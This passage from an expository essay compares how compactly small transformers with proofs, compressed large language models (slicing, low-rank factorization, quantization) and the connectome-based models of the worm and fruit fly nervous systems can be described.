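In the model that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the sum differed from the integral by 3 to 5 percent, depending on the frequency. Without trying every input, they could guarantee only an error bound of 48 to 70 percent, where 100 percent would be vacuous. The bound is loose for much the same reason as for the QK remainder. Rectangles that cover too much lie next to others that cover too little, and nobody knows how to account for the cancellation with little computation. The account also doesn't fit every network, since only 100 of 151 trained models had matching input and output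 frequencies in all their neurons.

The short formula was incomplete even where it fit. It predicts that each score is multiplied by $|\cos(\omega(a-b)/2)|$, which is close to zero for some pairs of inputs. But the formula fits the model's actual scores better without this factor ($R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86). Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weaker component in most neurons, at twice the main frequency, which supports the right answer exactly when the main term is small.

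*Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) goes further and gives a formula for the weights of a network that squares its activations instead of applying ReLU. The formula would be an extreme compression of the network, but Yip and colleagues object that the paper doesn't show that trained networks follow it closely enough.

### Attempts at larger models

The proofs for Max-of-K required people to work out the mechanism by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* tries to automate this step with a crosscoder, a network that describes the activations of all layers with one shared set of features. It applies the method to a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories. The bound for the whole model was vacuous, as expected, but the bounds for single MLP layers were not.

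Much of the error comes from features that feed into the same neuron and interact through its activation function. On average, the strongest feature supplied only 30 percent of a neuron's input. A penalty during the crosscoder's training raised that share to 80 percent but increased reconstruction error by 20 percent. With a milder penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63 percent of the full set's performance in the middle layer, compared with 10 percent without a penalty. The penalty should make proofs shorter, but it hasn't yet produced a useful bound for a complete language model.

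Other researchers have proved narrower statements about transformers. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) presents an algorithm that can prove that a given string fixes a model's output no matter what short text follows it. The researchers tested it on a one-layer transformer with layer normalization and an MLP. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies findings about attention, such as which tokens receive the most, for all inputs within a bounded distance of a known one. Both methods handle components that Max-of-K models lack, but neither gives a short account of everything a model does.

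The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the Max-of-K work, considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal and is instead developing explanations that estimate typical behaviour without bounding the worst case. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a method that estimates an untrained network's average output without running the network, and is more accurate than sampling when the network is wide. This is an encouraging sign that such estimates can handle the structureless noise that ruins worst-case bounds, but trained networks also contain structure that researchers still have to find.

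### Were the tasks chosen to compress?

Max-of-K and modular addition models have short descriptions because the tasks have short rules. The same one-line description would fit an animal trained to pick the largest of four numbers. The transformer's linear structure makes the description easier to check, because a verifier can use a few tables instead of running the model 16.8 million times.

This requires access to the weights. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) studies how many examples of inputs and correct outputs someone without that access would need to rule out every other function the architecture could compute. For some functions a manageable number is enough, but adding one attention head and six stream dimensions can make the number needed exponential in the length of the input.

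One objection is that researchers picked these tasks because they expected them to compress. Gross and colleagues say they wanted the simplest setting for testing whether formal reasoning about a model could beat brute force at all. Predicting text has no comparably short rule, so compressing these models is weak evidence that language models can be compressed.

A short rule doesn't guarantee a short account of the mechanism either. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the analysis of modular addition to other group operations, such as combining two rearrangements of five objects. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports compact proofs for 100 small networks trained on that task. Proofs based on the paper's own explanation guaranteed nearly 100 percent accuracy for about half of the networks and nothing for the rest, many of which turned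 out to deviate from the explanation. Proofs based on a rival explanation gave no useful guarantee for any network. All 100 networks had the same design and had learned the same task, so design and task weren't enough to determine how a network would do it.

ARC's *AlgZoo* offers a harder test. It contains transformers and recurrent networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, all trained on algorithmic tasks. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, the largest model that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and substantial work on a 432-parameter recurrent network hasn't fully explained it. ARC sets a high standard, since it wants an explanation that can be used to estimate the model's loss. Even so, the Max-of-K transformers were much easier to explain than the 432-parameter network, despite having nearly 20 times as many parameters.

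## Large language models: how far slicing, low-rank factors and quantization shrink them

Engineers compress language models that are thousands of times larger than the ones in those proofs, so that the models need less memory and run on cheaper hardware. They test average performance but don't guarantee worst-case performance. Their results show roughly how many bits a working model needs, and comparing their methods shows how much of the compression comes from linear algebra.

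### What the algebra saves exactly

As in the one-layer model, a change of coordinates inside a head's QK or OV circuit leaves the output the same. In the QK circuit, it inserts an invertible matrix $R$ that cancels out of the scores:

$$(R^{-T}W_Q)^T\,(R\,W_K)=W_Q^TW_K .$$

*Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) notes that softmax doesn't interfere, because it depends only on the scores. One can therefore choose $R$ so that a 64 by 64 block of $W_K$ becomes the identity matrix, which saves storing 4,096 numbers. Doing this for both pairs of matrices in all 144 heads of GPT-2 small saves 1,179,648 numbers.

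The residual stream's coordinates can also be changed, but normalization limits the changes to rotations. In *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, van Nierop (2024) counts 293,761 redundant parameters from these rotations in GPT-2 small. Including the other coordinate changes, the total is 1.47 million, or 1.2 percent of the model's 124 million parameters. The share in GPT-2 XL is 0.7 percent.

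For the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, van Nierop counts 201 million redundant numbers, or 0.3 percent. This is an overcount because LLaMA uses rotary position encoding, which rotates each pair of coordinates in a query or key by an angle that depends on the token's position. $R$ must leave those rotations undisturbed, and *GaugeQuant* (2026) points out that the only rotations that meet this condition are separate rotations within each pair. Even if we also count changes of scale, a head with 128 dimensions has only 128 free numbers between its queries and keys, instead of 16,384. This lowers LLaMA's total to about 118 million, or 0.2 percent.

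*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) notes that reordering a layer's heads also leaves its output unchanged. In GPT-2 small, exploiting this would save only 29 bits per layer. Doing the same with the units of an MLP would save about 31,000 bits, less than the storage for 2,000 weights.

Lossless file compression saves much more, about 30 percent, but for a reason unrelated to linear algebra. Most models store each weight in a 16-bit format that uses eight bits for the exponent, the power of two that sets the number's rough size. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) reports that these eight bits carry only about 2.6 bits of information, because most weights have similar sizes. A file of random numbers drawn from a bell curve would shrink slightly more than the trained language model Nemotron-H-8B, which combines attention with another kind of layer. *LCT* (2026) gives 2.55 bits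 for the exponents of the random numbers and 2.58 to 2.70 bits for those of the model's largest groups of weights.

### Slicing the residual stream

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, use the freedom to rotate the stream for an approximate saving. After they fold the linear parts of normalization into the neighbouring matrices, only a division by the vector's length remains. A rotation $Q$ doesn't change lengths, so for a stream vector $x$, written as a row,

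$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(xQ)\,Q^T=\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x).$$

Slicing starts by running sample text through the model to find the principal components of the residual stream before each block. These are perpendicular directions, ranked by how much of the stream vectors' total size lies along them. The method then rotates the stream so that these directions become its coordinates, which doesn't affect the output. Finally, it deletes the lowest-ranked coordinates, along with the matching rows or columns of every matrix connected to the stream.

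The principal directions differ from block to block, so each block needs its own rotation, and the model needs extra matrices to convert the residual stream from one block's coordinates to the next's. These matrices add back some of the parameters that slicing removes. Slicing 30 percent of the coordinates from Llama-2 70B leaves 51.6 billion parameters, about a quarter fewer than before.

The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles.

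| Model | Original | 10% sliced | 25% sliced | 30% sliced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 66B | 9.33 | 9.43 | 9.68 | 9.85 |
| Llama-2 7B | 5.47 | 5.89 | 7.24 | 8.12 |
| Llama-2 13B | 4.88 | 5.21 | 6.30 | 6.99 |
| Llama-2 70B | 3.32 | 3.69 | 4.60 | 5.05 |

The linear structure helps. When Ashkboos and colleagues deleted the smallest columns without rotating first, perplexity rose into the thousands after a few columns. OPT 66B, an older model, also has many directions that can be removed with little loss. But Llama-2 70B with 30 percent sliced off predicts the test text worse than the unsliced 13B model, which is about a quarter of the sliced model's size. The method looks better on multiple-choice tests, where Llama-2 70B with 25 percent sliced off kept 96 percent of its average accuracy without further training.

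Some newer models tolerate slicing much less. *IrekoGPT* (Moriello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment at 25 percent. Perplexity rose from 5.47 to 7.50 for Llama-2 7B, but from 6.24 to 13.73 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama 3.1 was trained on far more text, which may have left it with fewer spare directions. That can't be the full explanation, because perplexity for Qwen3-1.7B, another recent model, rose only from 16.71 to 21.53. *IrekoGPT* also extends the method by keeping all the rotated coordinates and letting the user choose how many to run. This is convenient on a phone, but it doesn't make the stored file smaller.

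### Low-rank factors

Low-rank factorization compresses each matrix separately, whereas slicing narrows the whole residual stream. It replaces an $m$ by $n$ matrix with the product of an $m$ by $r$ matrix and an $r$ by $n$ matrix, which takes $r(m+n)$ numbers instead of $mn$. For a square matrix, this saves space only if $r$ is less than half the width, so the method needs matrices that are close to low rank.

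The weights of language models mostly aren't low-rank. Uncompressed, OPT-2.7B has a perplexity of about 12.5. *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) reports that SVD-LLM, an established low-rank method, raises it to 15.2 at the mildest compression tested and to about 4,600 at the harshest, where the paper's improved method still reaches about 1,000. According to *Learning Functional Subspaces for Neural Network Compression* (2026), methods of this kind deteriorate sharply when they remove 70 percent of the parameters, and models stay usable at that level only if further training is used to choose which directions to keep.

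That paper also reports OPT models that had lower perplexity after 30 percent compression than before it. It attributes this to choosing the directions with text from the same dataset as the test text. The compressed models had specialized in Wikipedia articles, so they predicted that text better but were not more faithful copies of the originals.

Attention matrices may be an exception. *Sequential Functional Structured Tucker Compression for Large Language Model Attentions* (2026) describes a method that factors them jointly. When the method cut these matrices to a fifth of their original storage, the perplexity of five recent models rose to 1.21 to 1.83 times its original value, compared with 4.8 to 37 times for SVD-LLM. This test also used Wikipedia text for both fitting and scoring. In a model like Llama-3.1-8B, attention matrices hold about a sixth of the weights, so shrinking them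 this much would make the whole model only 13 percent smaller.

### Fewer bits per weight

Quantization has overtaken slicing and low-rank factors as a way to save storage. It keeps every weight but records each one less precisely. At 4 bits, for example, one can divide the range of a group of weights into 16 levels and store only the nearest level for each weight. A single very large weight stretches the range and spaces the levels too far apart for the other weights.

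Rotation solves this problem by spreading the large weight out. Multiplying by

$$\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which has half the maximum. With 4,096 coordinates, an isolated 64 becomes 1 or −1 in every place. Where the architecture allows it, a neighbouring matrix can absorb the reverse rotation at no cost. *GaugeQuant* confirms that this works between an attention head's values and its output, but not for the hidden units of an MLP, where the activation function is in the way.

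Rotations matter most when a model also rounds its activations, which have extreme outliers. *ThinQuant* (2026) fits rotations for Llama-3-70B in under 12 minutes. With weights, activations and stored keys and values all at 4 bits, the model then has a perplexity of 5.63, compared with 7.55 for an earlier method that took 111 minutes.

GPTQ, a widely used method for compressing only the weights, rounds a matrix one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to offset the error. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) reports its effect on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Perplexity rises from 11.0 at 16 bits to 12.0 at about 4 bits and 15.2 at about 3, and the method fails at about 2 bits, where perplexity is 358. A variant called HPTQ reaches 22.6 at 2 bits, still about twice the 16-bit value.

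The strongest results at 2 and 3 bits come from trellis codes, in which each weight's value depends on its own bits and those of the weights before it. *Computed Permutation Trellis Coding* (2026) tests several such codes on Llama 3.1 and reports that average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests at 3 bits is within about a point of the 16-bit models'. It also measures how far each compressed model's predictions diverge from the original's, which is a better test of faithfulness. For one code on the 8B model, the Kullback–Leibler divergence was 0.010 at 4 bits and 0.041 at 3 bits.

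At 2 bits the losses are visible. *RoleQ* (2026) rescored a copy of Llama-3.1-8B made with QTIP, a leading trellis method. The copy's perplexity was 8.83, against 7.23 for the original, and its average on simple multiple-choice tests fell from 71.5 to 68.1 percent. The copy takes an eighth of the space, which is a far better trade-off between size and performance than slicing off a quarter of the same model's stream.

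Claims of fewer than 2 bits per weight need care because some leave out part of what must be stored. *BTC-LLM* (2025) examines a scheme that keeps two of every four weights and stores only their signs. The signs take half a bit per weight, averaged over all four, but the file must also record which two weights were kept. That takes three more bits per group and brings the total to 1.25 bits per weight. In *Post-Training Ternarization of Qwen3-4B Capability, Effective Bit Budget, Storage Compression, and Deployment* (2026), nearly all of a model's weights become −1, 0 or 1 times a scale, at a measured 1.64 bits each, but the packed file shrank only from 8.29 to 3.96 gibibytes.

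### How much of this comes from linear algebra

Most of the saving from quantization would be available for random numbers too. If weights follow a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$, the fewest bits per weight that allow a mean squared error of $D$ are

$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D}.$$

Each extra bit divides the quantization error by four, regardless of the weights' role in the network. Four bits leave an error of 1/256 of the weights' variance, and two bits leave 1/16. The divergence between the 70B model and its compressed copies also falls by a factor of four with each extra bit.

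Linear algebra adds to this because a layer's inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, and an error matters less where the inputs are small. The saving from using this, at high precision, is

$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{\text{arithmetic mean of the variances}}{\text{geometric mean of the variances}}$$

bits per weight. If half the directions had 16 times the variance of the other half, the means would be 8.5 and 4, and the saving would be 0.54 bits. That is useful at 2 or 3 bits per weight but small next to the 12 bits saved by going from 16 to 4.

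Existing methods already get most of this saving. *WaterSIC* (2026) proves that its quantizer comes within 0.255 bits per weight of the theoretical limit. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy (2026), in *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication II*, calculate that GPTQ with a random rotation is within another 0.1 bits of that quantizer on inputs measured in Llama-3-8B. A better method of this kind could therefore save only about a third of a bit more per weight. The limit applies to high precision and treats the weights as random, so compressing them much further would require exploiting a pattern in them.

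### Which abilities go first

The 2-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B scores 59.9 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, down from the original's 68.3 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the copy keeps 81 percent of the original's margin above chance, compared with 91 percent on the simpler tests. The model with ternary weights similarly stays well above chance on simple yes-or-no questions but loses a lot on MMLU and on hard science questions.

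Quantization also makes models worse at mathematics. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) reports an average drop in accuracy of 7 percent on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with larger drops on harder problems and in smaller models.

Engineers can partly choose which abilities a compressed model keeps. *RoleQ* compares two ways of choosing which weights to store most precisely. Judging a weight's importance on ordinary text gave the best perplexity and the worst factual recall, and judging it on factual questions did the reverse. A compressed model can therefore score well on the test its makers optimized for and worse on others.

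### How many facts a weight can hold

The facts stored in a model set a minimum length for any faithful description of it, as they would for a brain. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can store by training models on biographies of invented people with random attributes. A birth date drawn from 12 months, 28 days and 200 years carries 16 bits, and all of one person's attributes carry 47.6 bits. A model's errors on these facts give a lower bound on the number of bits it stored.

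Models of many sizes and designs stored about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures to each fact, and about 2 bits after 1,000. Rounding the weights to 8 bits did not reduce this capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits with GPTQ reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. The knowledge was also spread through the network. In models near capacity, removing the last of $L$ layers could destroy much more than $1/L$ of the stored knowledge.

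In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small models on random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Going from 16-bit to 32-bit training raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra digits stored nothing. Both figures are lower limits on what the weights could hold, because training may not find the best way to use them.

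These figures limit how far a model full of unrelated facts can be compressed. At 2 bits per parameter, a faithful copy could be at most 8 times smaller than a 16-bit original, and at 3.6 bits, at most 4.4 times smaller.

It is unclear how much of their capacity ordinary language models use. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorize individual samples until their capacity is full, then learn more general patterns, which may have shorter descriptions. Allen-Zhu and Li found that if seven-eighths of the training text was junk, a model could store up to 20 times less of the useful part. So the lower limit for compressing Llama could be well below 2 bits per parameter.

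Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) show in *Linger and Lose* that perplexity can greatly understate how much knowledge a model loses. They trained small models on more biographies than the models could store. A model with 25 million parameters and mostly ternary weights had 1.58 times the perplexity of its 16-bit counterpart but stored only 9 percent as much knowledge. Much of this loss came from instability late in training, and a different training schedule increased the stored knowledge 2.7-fold. When they instead quantized finished models, the methods they tested preserved no measurable knowledge below 4 bits. Llama's 2-bit copy does much better on MMLU. It may have had more spare capacity, and picking the right answer from four options is also easier than recalling it.

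### A file to run or a summary to read

The 2-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B is a compression in the information-theoretic sense, and a machine can run it, but it isn't a summary that a person can use. Supporting the claim that transformers are easier to summarize than brains would require such a summary.

At 2 bits per weight, the copy would take about 2 billion bytes, roughly as much as the text of 4,000 novels. It would be harder to read than the original, because rotation spreads each large weight over many coordinates and a trellis code ties the value of each weight to the bits of its neighbours. The better a code is, the more its output looks like random bits, since a better code could remove any visible pattern.

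Slicing comes closer to a result that a person could state in words. A quarter of the directions in OPT 66B's residual stream hardly affect its predictions, though this doesn't explain what the other three quarters do. The engineers who compress Llama-3.1-8B aren't looking for a description of how it works, and nobody has one as short and usable as "output the largest number" is for the Max-of-K models.

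## Worm and fly: two nervous systems with a complete wiring diagram

Engineers who compress Llama start from a file that holds every weight. Biologists have no such file for any animal, but they have complete connectomes (maps of which neurons connect to which) for a few small ones, including the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. These two are good cases for testing how short a description of a nervous system can get.

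### The worm's 302 neurons

In *The structure of the nervous system of the nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (1986), White, Southgate and colleagues traced all 302 neurons of the adult worm through electron micrographs of thin slices. They recorded the chemical synapses, where one cell releases a transmitter onto another, and the gap junctions, which join cells electrically. Some errors are likely, because a person following a long, featureless bundle of fibres can switch to the wrong fibre (OpenWorm, *White et al. 1986*).

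The arrangement is nearly the same in every worm, and White and colleagues sorted neurons of similar shape and wiring into 118 classes. A table of all pairs of neurons has about 91,000 entries, while a table of all pairs of classes has about 14,000. The second table is only about 6.5 times smaller because a class typically contains just a left and a right copy of the same cell.

Neither table is enough to reproduce what the worm does. Micrographs show where two neurons touch but not how strong or fast the connection is, and they often leave its sign unclear. For example, the neuron AFD can inhibit the neuron AIY with one transmitter, yet it excites AIY because it also releases neuropeptides. These small proteins can diffuse to cells with no synapse in between, so some of the connections the worm uses are missing from the map. The animal's internal state and past experience also strengthen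 some connections and weaken others. A transformer file with the same gaps would list which weights are nonzero and give a rough hint of their sizes, but it would omit some connections.

### Stimulating neurons one at a time

*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports how signals actually travel between the worm's neurons. The researchers bred worms whose neurons respond to a focused beam of light and glow more brightly when active. They immobilized 113 worms and activated one neuron every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes per worm, while recording the others. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, two thirds of all possible pairs in the head, testing some pairs once and others as many as 59 times.

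Only 1,310 pairs, or 6 percent, passed a strict test for a reliable response. A neuron can respond to another without a direct connection, since the signal can pass through other neurons. If the neurons responded linearly and $W$ were the matrix of their direct effects on one another, the total effects would be $B=(I-W)^{-1}-I$. This is the same sum over routes of any length that Ameisen and colleagues use to prune their graphs of Haiku. Randi and colleagues measured something like $B$, whereas the connectome approximates $W$. In a linear network one could recover the direct effects from $W=I-(I+B)^{-1}$, but this would require measurements of every pair. Randi and colleagues also think inferring direct connections might need less noisy measurements than theirs.

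They also tested the other direction, simulating the network to predict the responses from the wiring. The simulation took connection strengths from synapse counts and signs from gene expression, and it used standard assumptions about timing. Pairs of neurons with a strong predicted response tended to respond more strongly. Across all pairs, though, the fit had an $R^2$ below zero, so it was worse than predicting the average response for every pair.

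Randi and colleagues then adjusted the strengths and signs of the simulated connections to best match their measurements, without adding any connections to the wiring diagram. The fit improved but was still poor. They also tested 18 mutant worms that lack a protein that neurons use to release neuropeptides. The wiring diagram predicted the mutants' responses somewhat better than those of normal worms, as expected if neuropeptides carry some of the signals, but the agreement was still poor.

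The clearest example is RID, a neuron with few and weak outgoing synapses. In normal worms, activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that, according to the wiring, should hardly have responded. In the mutants those responses were weaker or absent. A search for similar cases found 53 pairs that responded in normal worms but not in mutants. This is probably an undercount, but it is only 4 percent of the 1,310 pairs, so missing neuropeptide signals probably explain just part of the mismatch. Some of it may come from wrong assumptions in the simulation. The researchers also counted two neurons as wired together if a single contact appeared in any one of four worms, which makes the mismatch look larger.

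The measured responses better predicted which neurons are active together when nobody stimulates them. For each connected pair, Randi and colleagues fitted a curve that converts the first neuron's activity into the second's, using at most two terms built from decaying exponentials. If each curve took six numbers, all 1,310 curves would take about 8,000. That is a short description of the head's 188 neurons, but it's an average over many worms, and individual responses varied in size, timing and even sign. It also doesn't describe what happens when two neurons are active together. One can't learn that by stimulating each neuron alone, as with the ReLU unit that needs two inputs to switch on.

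Modellers now use these measurements to test their simulations. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, published in December 2025, simulates a core group of neurons that control crawling, stimulates them one at a time and compares the resulting map with the measured one. *Causal-fate dynamics of unrealized influence* (2026) applies a model based on the connectome to 23,180 of the measured pairs. It fits the model's readout to the same measurements the model should reproduce, so a good match would be weaker evidence than a correct prediction about new worms.

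### One loop for most of the head

Much simpler summaries of the worm's neural activity exist. In *Global brain dynamics embed the motor command sequence of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Kato, Kaplan and colleagues (2015) recorded about 100 head neurons at once in each of five immobilized worms. They then computed the principal components of the activity, as slicing does for a transformer's residual stream. Most of the active neurons took part in one coordinated pattern, which traces a loop through the space of these components.

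The loop corresponds to commands for movement. The review *Sensorimotor integration in Caenorhabditis elegans* describes two groups of neurons that alternate in activity, one associated with crawling forward and the other with reversing. Other neurons fire briefly at the transitions, when a freely moving worm would turn. Crawling worms show similar but not identical patterns. *Nested Neuronal Dynamics Orchestrate a Behavioral Hierarchy across Timescales* reports nearly the same loop in recordings that also cover the tail and the motor neurons along the body.

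This is a large compression of the recordings. With 100 neurons and 1,000 moments in time, a recording has 100,000 numbers. If three components were enough, 3,000 values over time and 300 numbers relating the components to the neurons could replace it. But the shorter version describes only what the neurons did and leaves out the wiring and rules that produced the activity. Someone who has only the loop can tell that the worm is about to reverse but can't work out what would happen after removing a neuron or activating RID.

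The loop also leaves out fluctuations within a state and faster activity nested inside the slow cycle. The components are computed separately for each animal, so *A quantitative model of conserved macroscopic dynamics predicts future motor commands* had to find a set of neurons that the experimenters had identified in all five worms before it could use one model for several of them. An immobilized worm also has little to respond to, which may make its activity look simpler than it would under other conditions.

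### The fly's wiring

The fly's brain has about 460 times as many neurons as the worm's whole nervous system. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presented the FlyWire connectome, which researchers and volunteers reconstructed from images of one adult female. It contains 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. Many pairs of neurons are connected by more than one synapse. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* counts 2.7 million connected pairs above a minimum connection strength, or one in every 7,200 possible pairs.

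At that density, recording where each connection lies takes about 14 bits, so the full list fits in about 5 million bytes. The weights of GPT-2 small, at 16 bits each, take about 50 times as much. This supports Quintin Pope's point that sparse wiring shortens a description, though the comparison makes the fly look more compressible than it is, because the list omits connection strengths and everything else that micrographs don't show.

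A companion study to the connectome sorts the neurons into more than 8,400 cell types. An early version of that work, *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes reveals principles of circuit*, compared FlyWire with an earlier map of part of another fly's brain. Cell counts for each type and strong connections mostly matched, but connection strengths varied surprisingly, both between the two flies and within each one. The most common cell type in the mushroom body, a structure flies need for learning, had almost twice as many cells in FlyWire. A description by cell type is therefore good for flies in general but less accurate for any particular fly.

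Some features of the wiring have even shorter descriptions. *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology and reveals functionally relevant*, a 2025 paper, predicts the layout of connections between brain regions from the rule that connections become exponentially rarer with distance. Such a rule can describe the overall pattern without specifying the particular connections that make a circuit work.

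### A visual system with 734 free parameters

The strongest evidence that a fly's brain can be compressed comes from its optic lobes, which process what its eyes see. The eye's surface consists of 700 to 900 small units in a hexagonal grid, and each unit has a column of neurons behind it. The columns have nearly the same cell types and wiring.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, used this repetition to model the part of the lobe that detects motion. They joined local reconstructions into one standard pattern of connections and repeated it over 721 columns. The result has 64 cell types, 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections. Each neuron has a voltage $V_i$ that follows

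$$\tau_{t_i}\frac{dV_i}{dt}=-V_i+\sum_j \alpha_{t_it_j}\,\sigma_{t_it_j}\,N_{ij}\,\max(V_j,0)+V^{\mathrm{rest}}_{t_i}+e_i .$$

Here $t_i$ is the type of neuron $i$, $N_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $j$, $\sigma$ is the sign of the connection and $e_i$ is the input from the eye. The researchers took $N$ from the connectome and $\sigma$ mainly from gene expression. They fitted only the time constant $\tau$ and resting voltage $V^{\mathrm{rest}}$ of each cell type, and the strength $\alpha$ of a single synapse between each pair of connected types. They counted one large neuron as two types because it behaves differently in two parts of the lobe, so there are 65 time constants, 65 resting voltages and 604 synapse strengths.

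They also calculated how many parameters they would have had to fit with fewer assumptions.

| Assumption added | Parameters to fit |
|---|---|
| None: any neuron can connect to any other | 2.2 billion |
| Every column has the same wiring | 3.0 million |
| Connections reach at most five columns away | 385,000 |
| Only the 604 observed connections between types exist | 55,000 |
| Strength is proportional to the number of synapses | 734 |

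Repetition across columns gives the largest reduction, a factor of about 720. The last step reduces the number of parameters 75-fold, but mostly by using values measured by microscopy. A complete description of the model still takes 3,693 numbers, including 604 signs and 2,355 synapse counts, or one number for every 410 connections.

The researchers built this repetition into the model by copying one pattern across the grid. Real columns differ slightly, so a faithful description of one fly would have to list the differences.

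### What the visual model got right and wrong

Lappalainen and colleagues trained the model to estimate motion in clips from an animated film, assuming that the real circuit does something similar. They did not fit the model to recordings from flies. A small decoding network, with about ten times as many weights as the model has free parameters, turned the neurons' activity into motion estimates. The decoder received activity from only one moment at a time, so the fly model had to detect the motion itself. The team trained 50 copies of the model, selected the ten that did the task best and compared them with the results of 26 earlier studies.

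Some neurons in the fly respond more strongly when light increases and others when it decreases. The ten models' median response had the right preference for all 32 cell types whose preference was known from experiments, but networks with the real wiring and random values for the fitted parameters also did well on this test. The models' predictions about the direction of motion are better evidence, because the networks with random values did poorly at them. The models correctly identified the T4 and T5 neurons as motion detectors, T4 for bright edges and T5 for dark ones, and correctly predicted that the main neurons feeding them don't prefer a direction.

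In the best group of models, the neuron Tm4, a major input to T5, responded to flashes of light with the wrong sign. A larger problem is that the 50 trained models made different predictions. In real flies, T4c neurons respond to upward motion. They did in some models, but in others they preferred downward motion or had no preference. Average task error was 5.297 for the upward group, 5.316 for the downward group and 5.357 for the group with no preference, so the models with T4c reversed did the task almost as well as the correct ones. The wiring and the task therefore don't determine T4c's preferred direction on their own. But one measurement from a real T4c neuron is enough to identify the right group, and the models in that group also have the right preferences for two other cell types, Mi4 and Mi9.

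Lappalainen and colleagues also tried to shorten the list of cell types. Merging the four kinds of T4 into one type, and the four kinds of T5 into another, did not make the predictions worse. Merging all the types into three (excitatory, inhibitory and mixed) made the predictions about as bad as those of the random networks.

Sparse wiring probably helped as well. The researchers built artificial networks that classify handwritten digits, then tried to reconstruct each one from its wiring and its task. The median correlation between a neuron's responses in the original and in the reconstruction was 0.85 when 10 percent of the possible connections existed, but only 0.38 when 80 percent did. When the reconstruction also used estimates of connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density.

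All of these comparisons with flies involve preferences, tuning curves and responses to simple stimuli. None measures the model's error on the circuit's complete activity as a fly watches a natural scene, so they don't show that 3,693 numbers reproduce that activity to a stated accuracy. The model also leaves out gap junctions and neuromodulation, and detecting motion is only one of the circuit's functions.

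### A spiking model of the whole brain

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons from FlyWire with a single free parameter. All the neurons follow the same equations,

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=\frac{g-(v-V_{\mathrm{rest}})}{T},\qquad \frac{dg}{dt}=-\frac{g}{\tau},$$

in which $v$ is the voltage and $g$ is the input from other neurons. When a neuron fires, every synapse it makes raises or lowers the target's $g$ by 0.275 millivolts, depending on the transmitter. That number is the free parameter. A neuron fires when its voltage rises from −52 to −45 millivolts. With the paper's values for $T$ (20 milliseconds) and $\tau$ (5 milliseconds), a resting neuron needs input from about 160 excitatory synapses at the same moment to reach that threshold.

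Shiu and colleagues activated the model's taste neurons and checked whether MN9 fired. MN9 is a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. Activating the sugar neurons made MN9 fire in every simulation. After the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the result depends on the real wiring.

They then activated 106 types of neuron in living flies and checked whether the proboscis moved. The model predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of them produced it. Of the 95 types for which it predicted no movement, 4 produced movement anyway. The model was right 95 percent of the time, while always guessing "no movement" would have been right 87 percent of the time. Across all 164 predictions the researchers could test, 91 percent were correct. Excluding these 106, the figure was 84 percent.

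Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low levels of salt. In the model, these neurons inhibited MN9, though not enough to overcome a strong sugar signal, and experiments confirmed both predictions. In another circuit, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons have 103 and 78 synapses onto a cell that helps trigger antennal grooming. The model correctly predicted that only the first group would activate the cell strongly. In the simulation, the second group also excites three inhibitory neurons that cancel its direct effect. As with virtual weights in a transformer, the size of a direct connection can be misleading.

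The failures reflect what the model leaves out. Simulated neurons are silent until they receive input, so inhibiting a silent one changes nothing. This may be why the model missed the effect of a cell type called Phantom, which probably works by silencing another inhibitory neuron. The model also predicted little effect from a type called Usnea, although silencing Usnea in real flies reduces feeding. Shiu and colleagues found that disabling a gene Usnea needs to process neuropeptides had the same effect as silencing it, which suggests that neuropeptides carry its signals. Shiu and colleagues don't expect the model's exact firing rates to be accurate.

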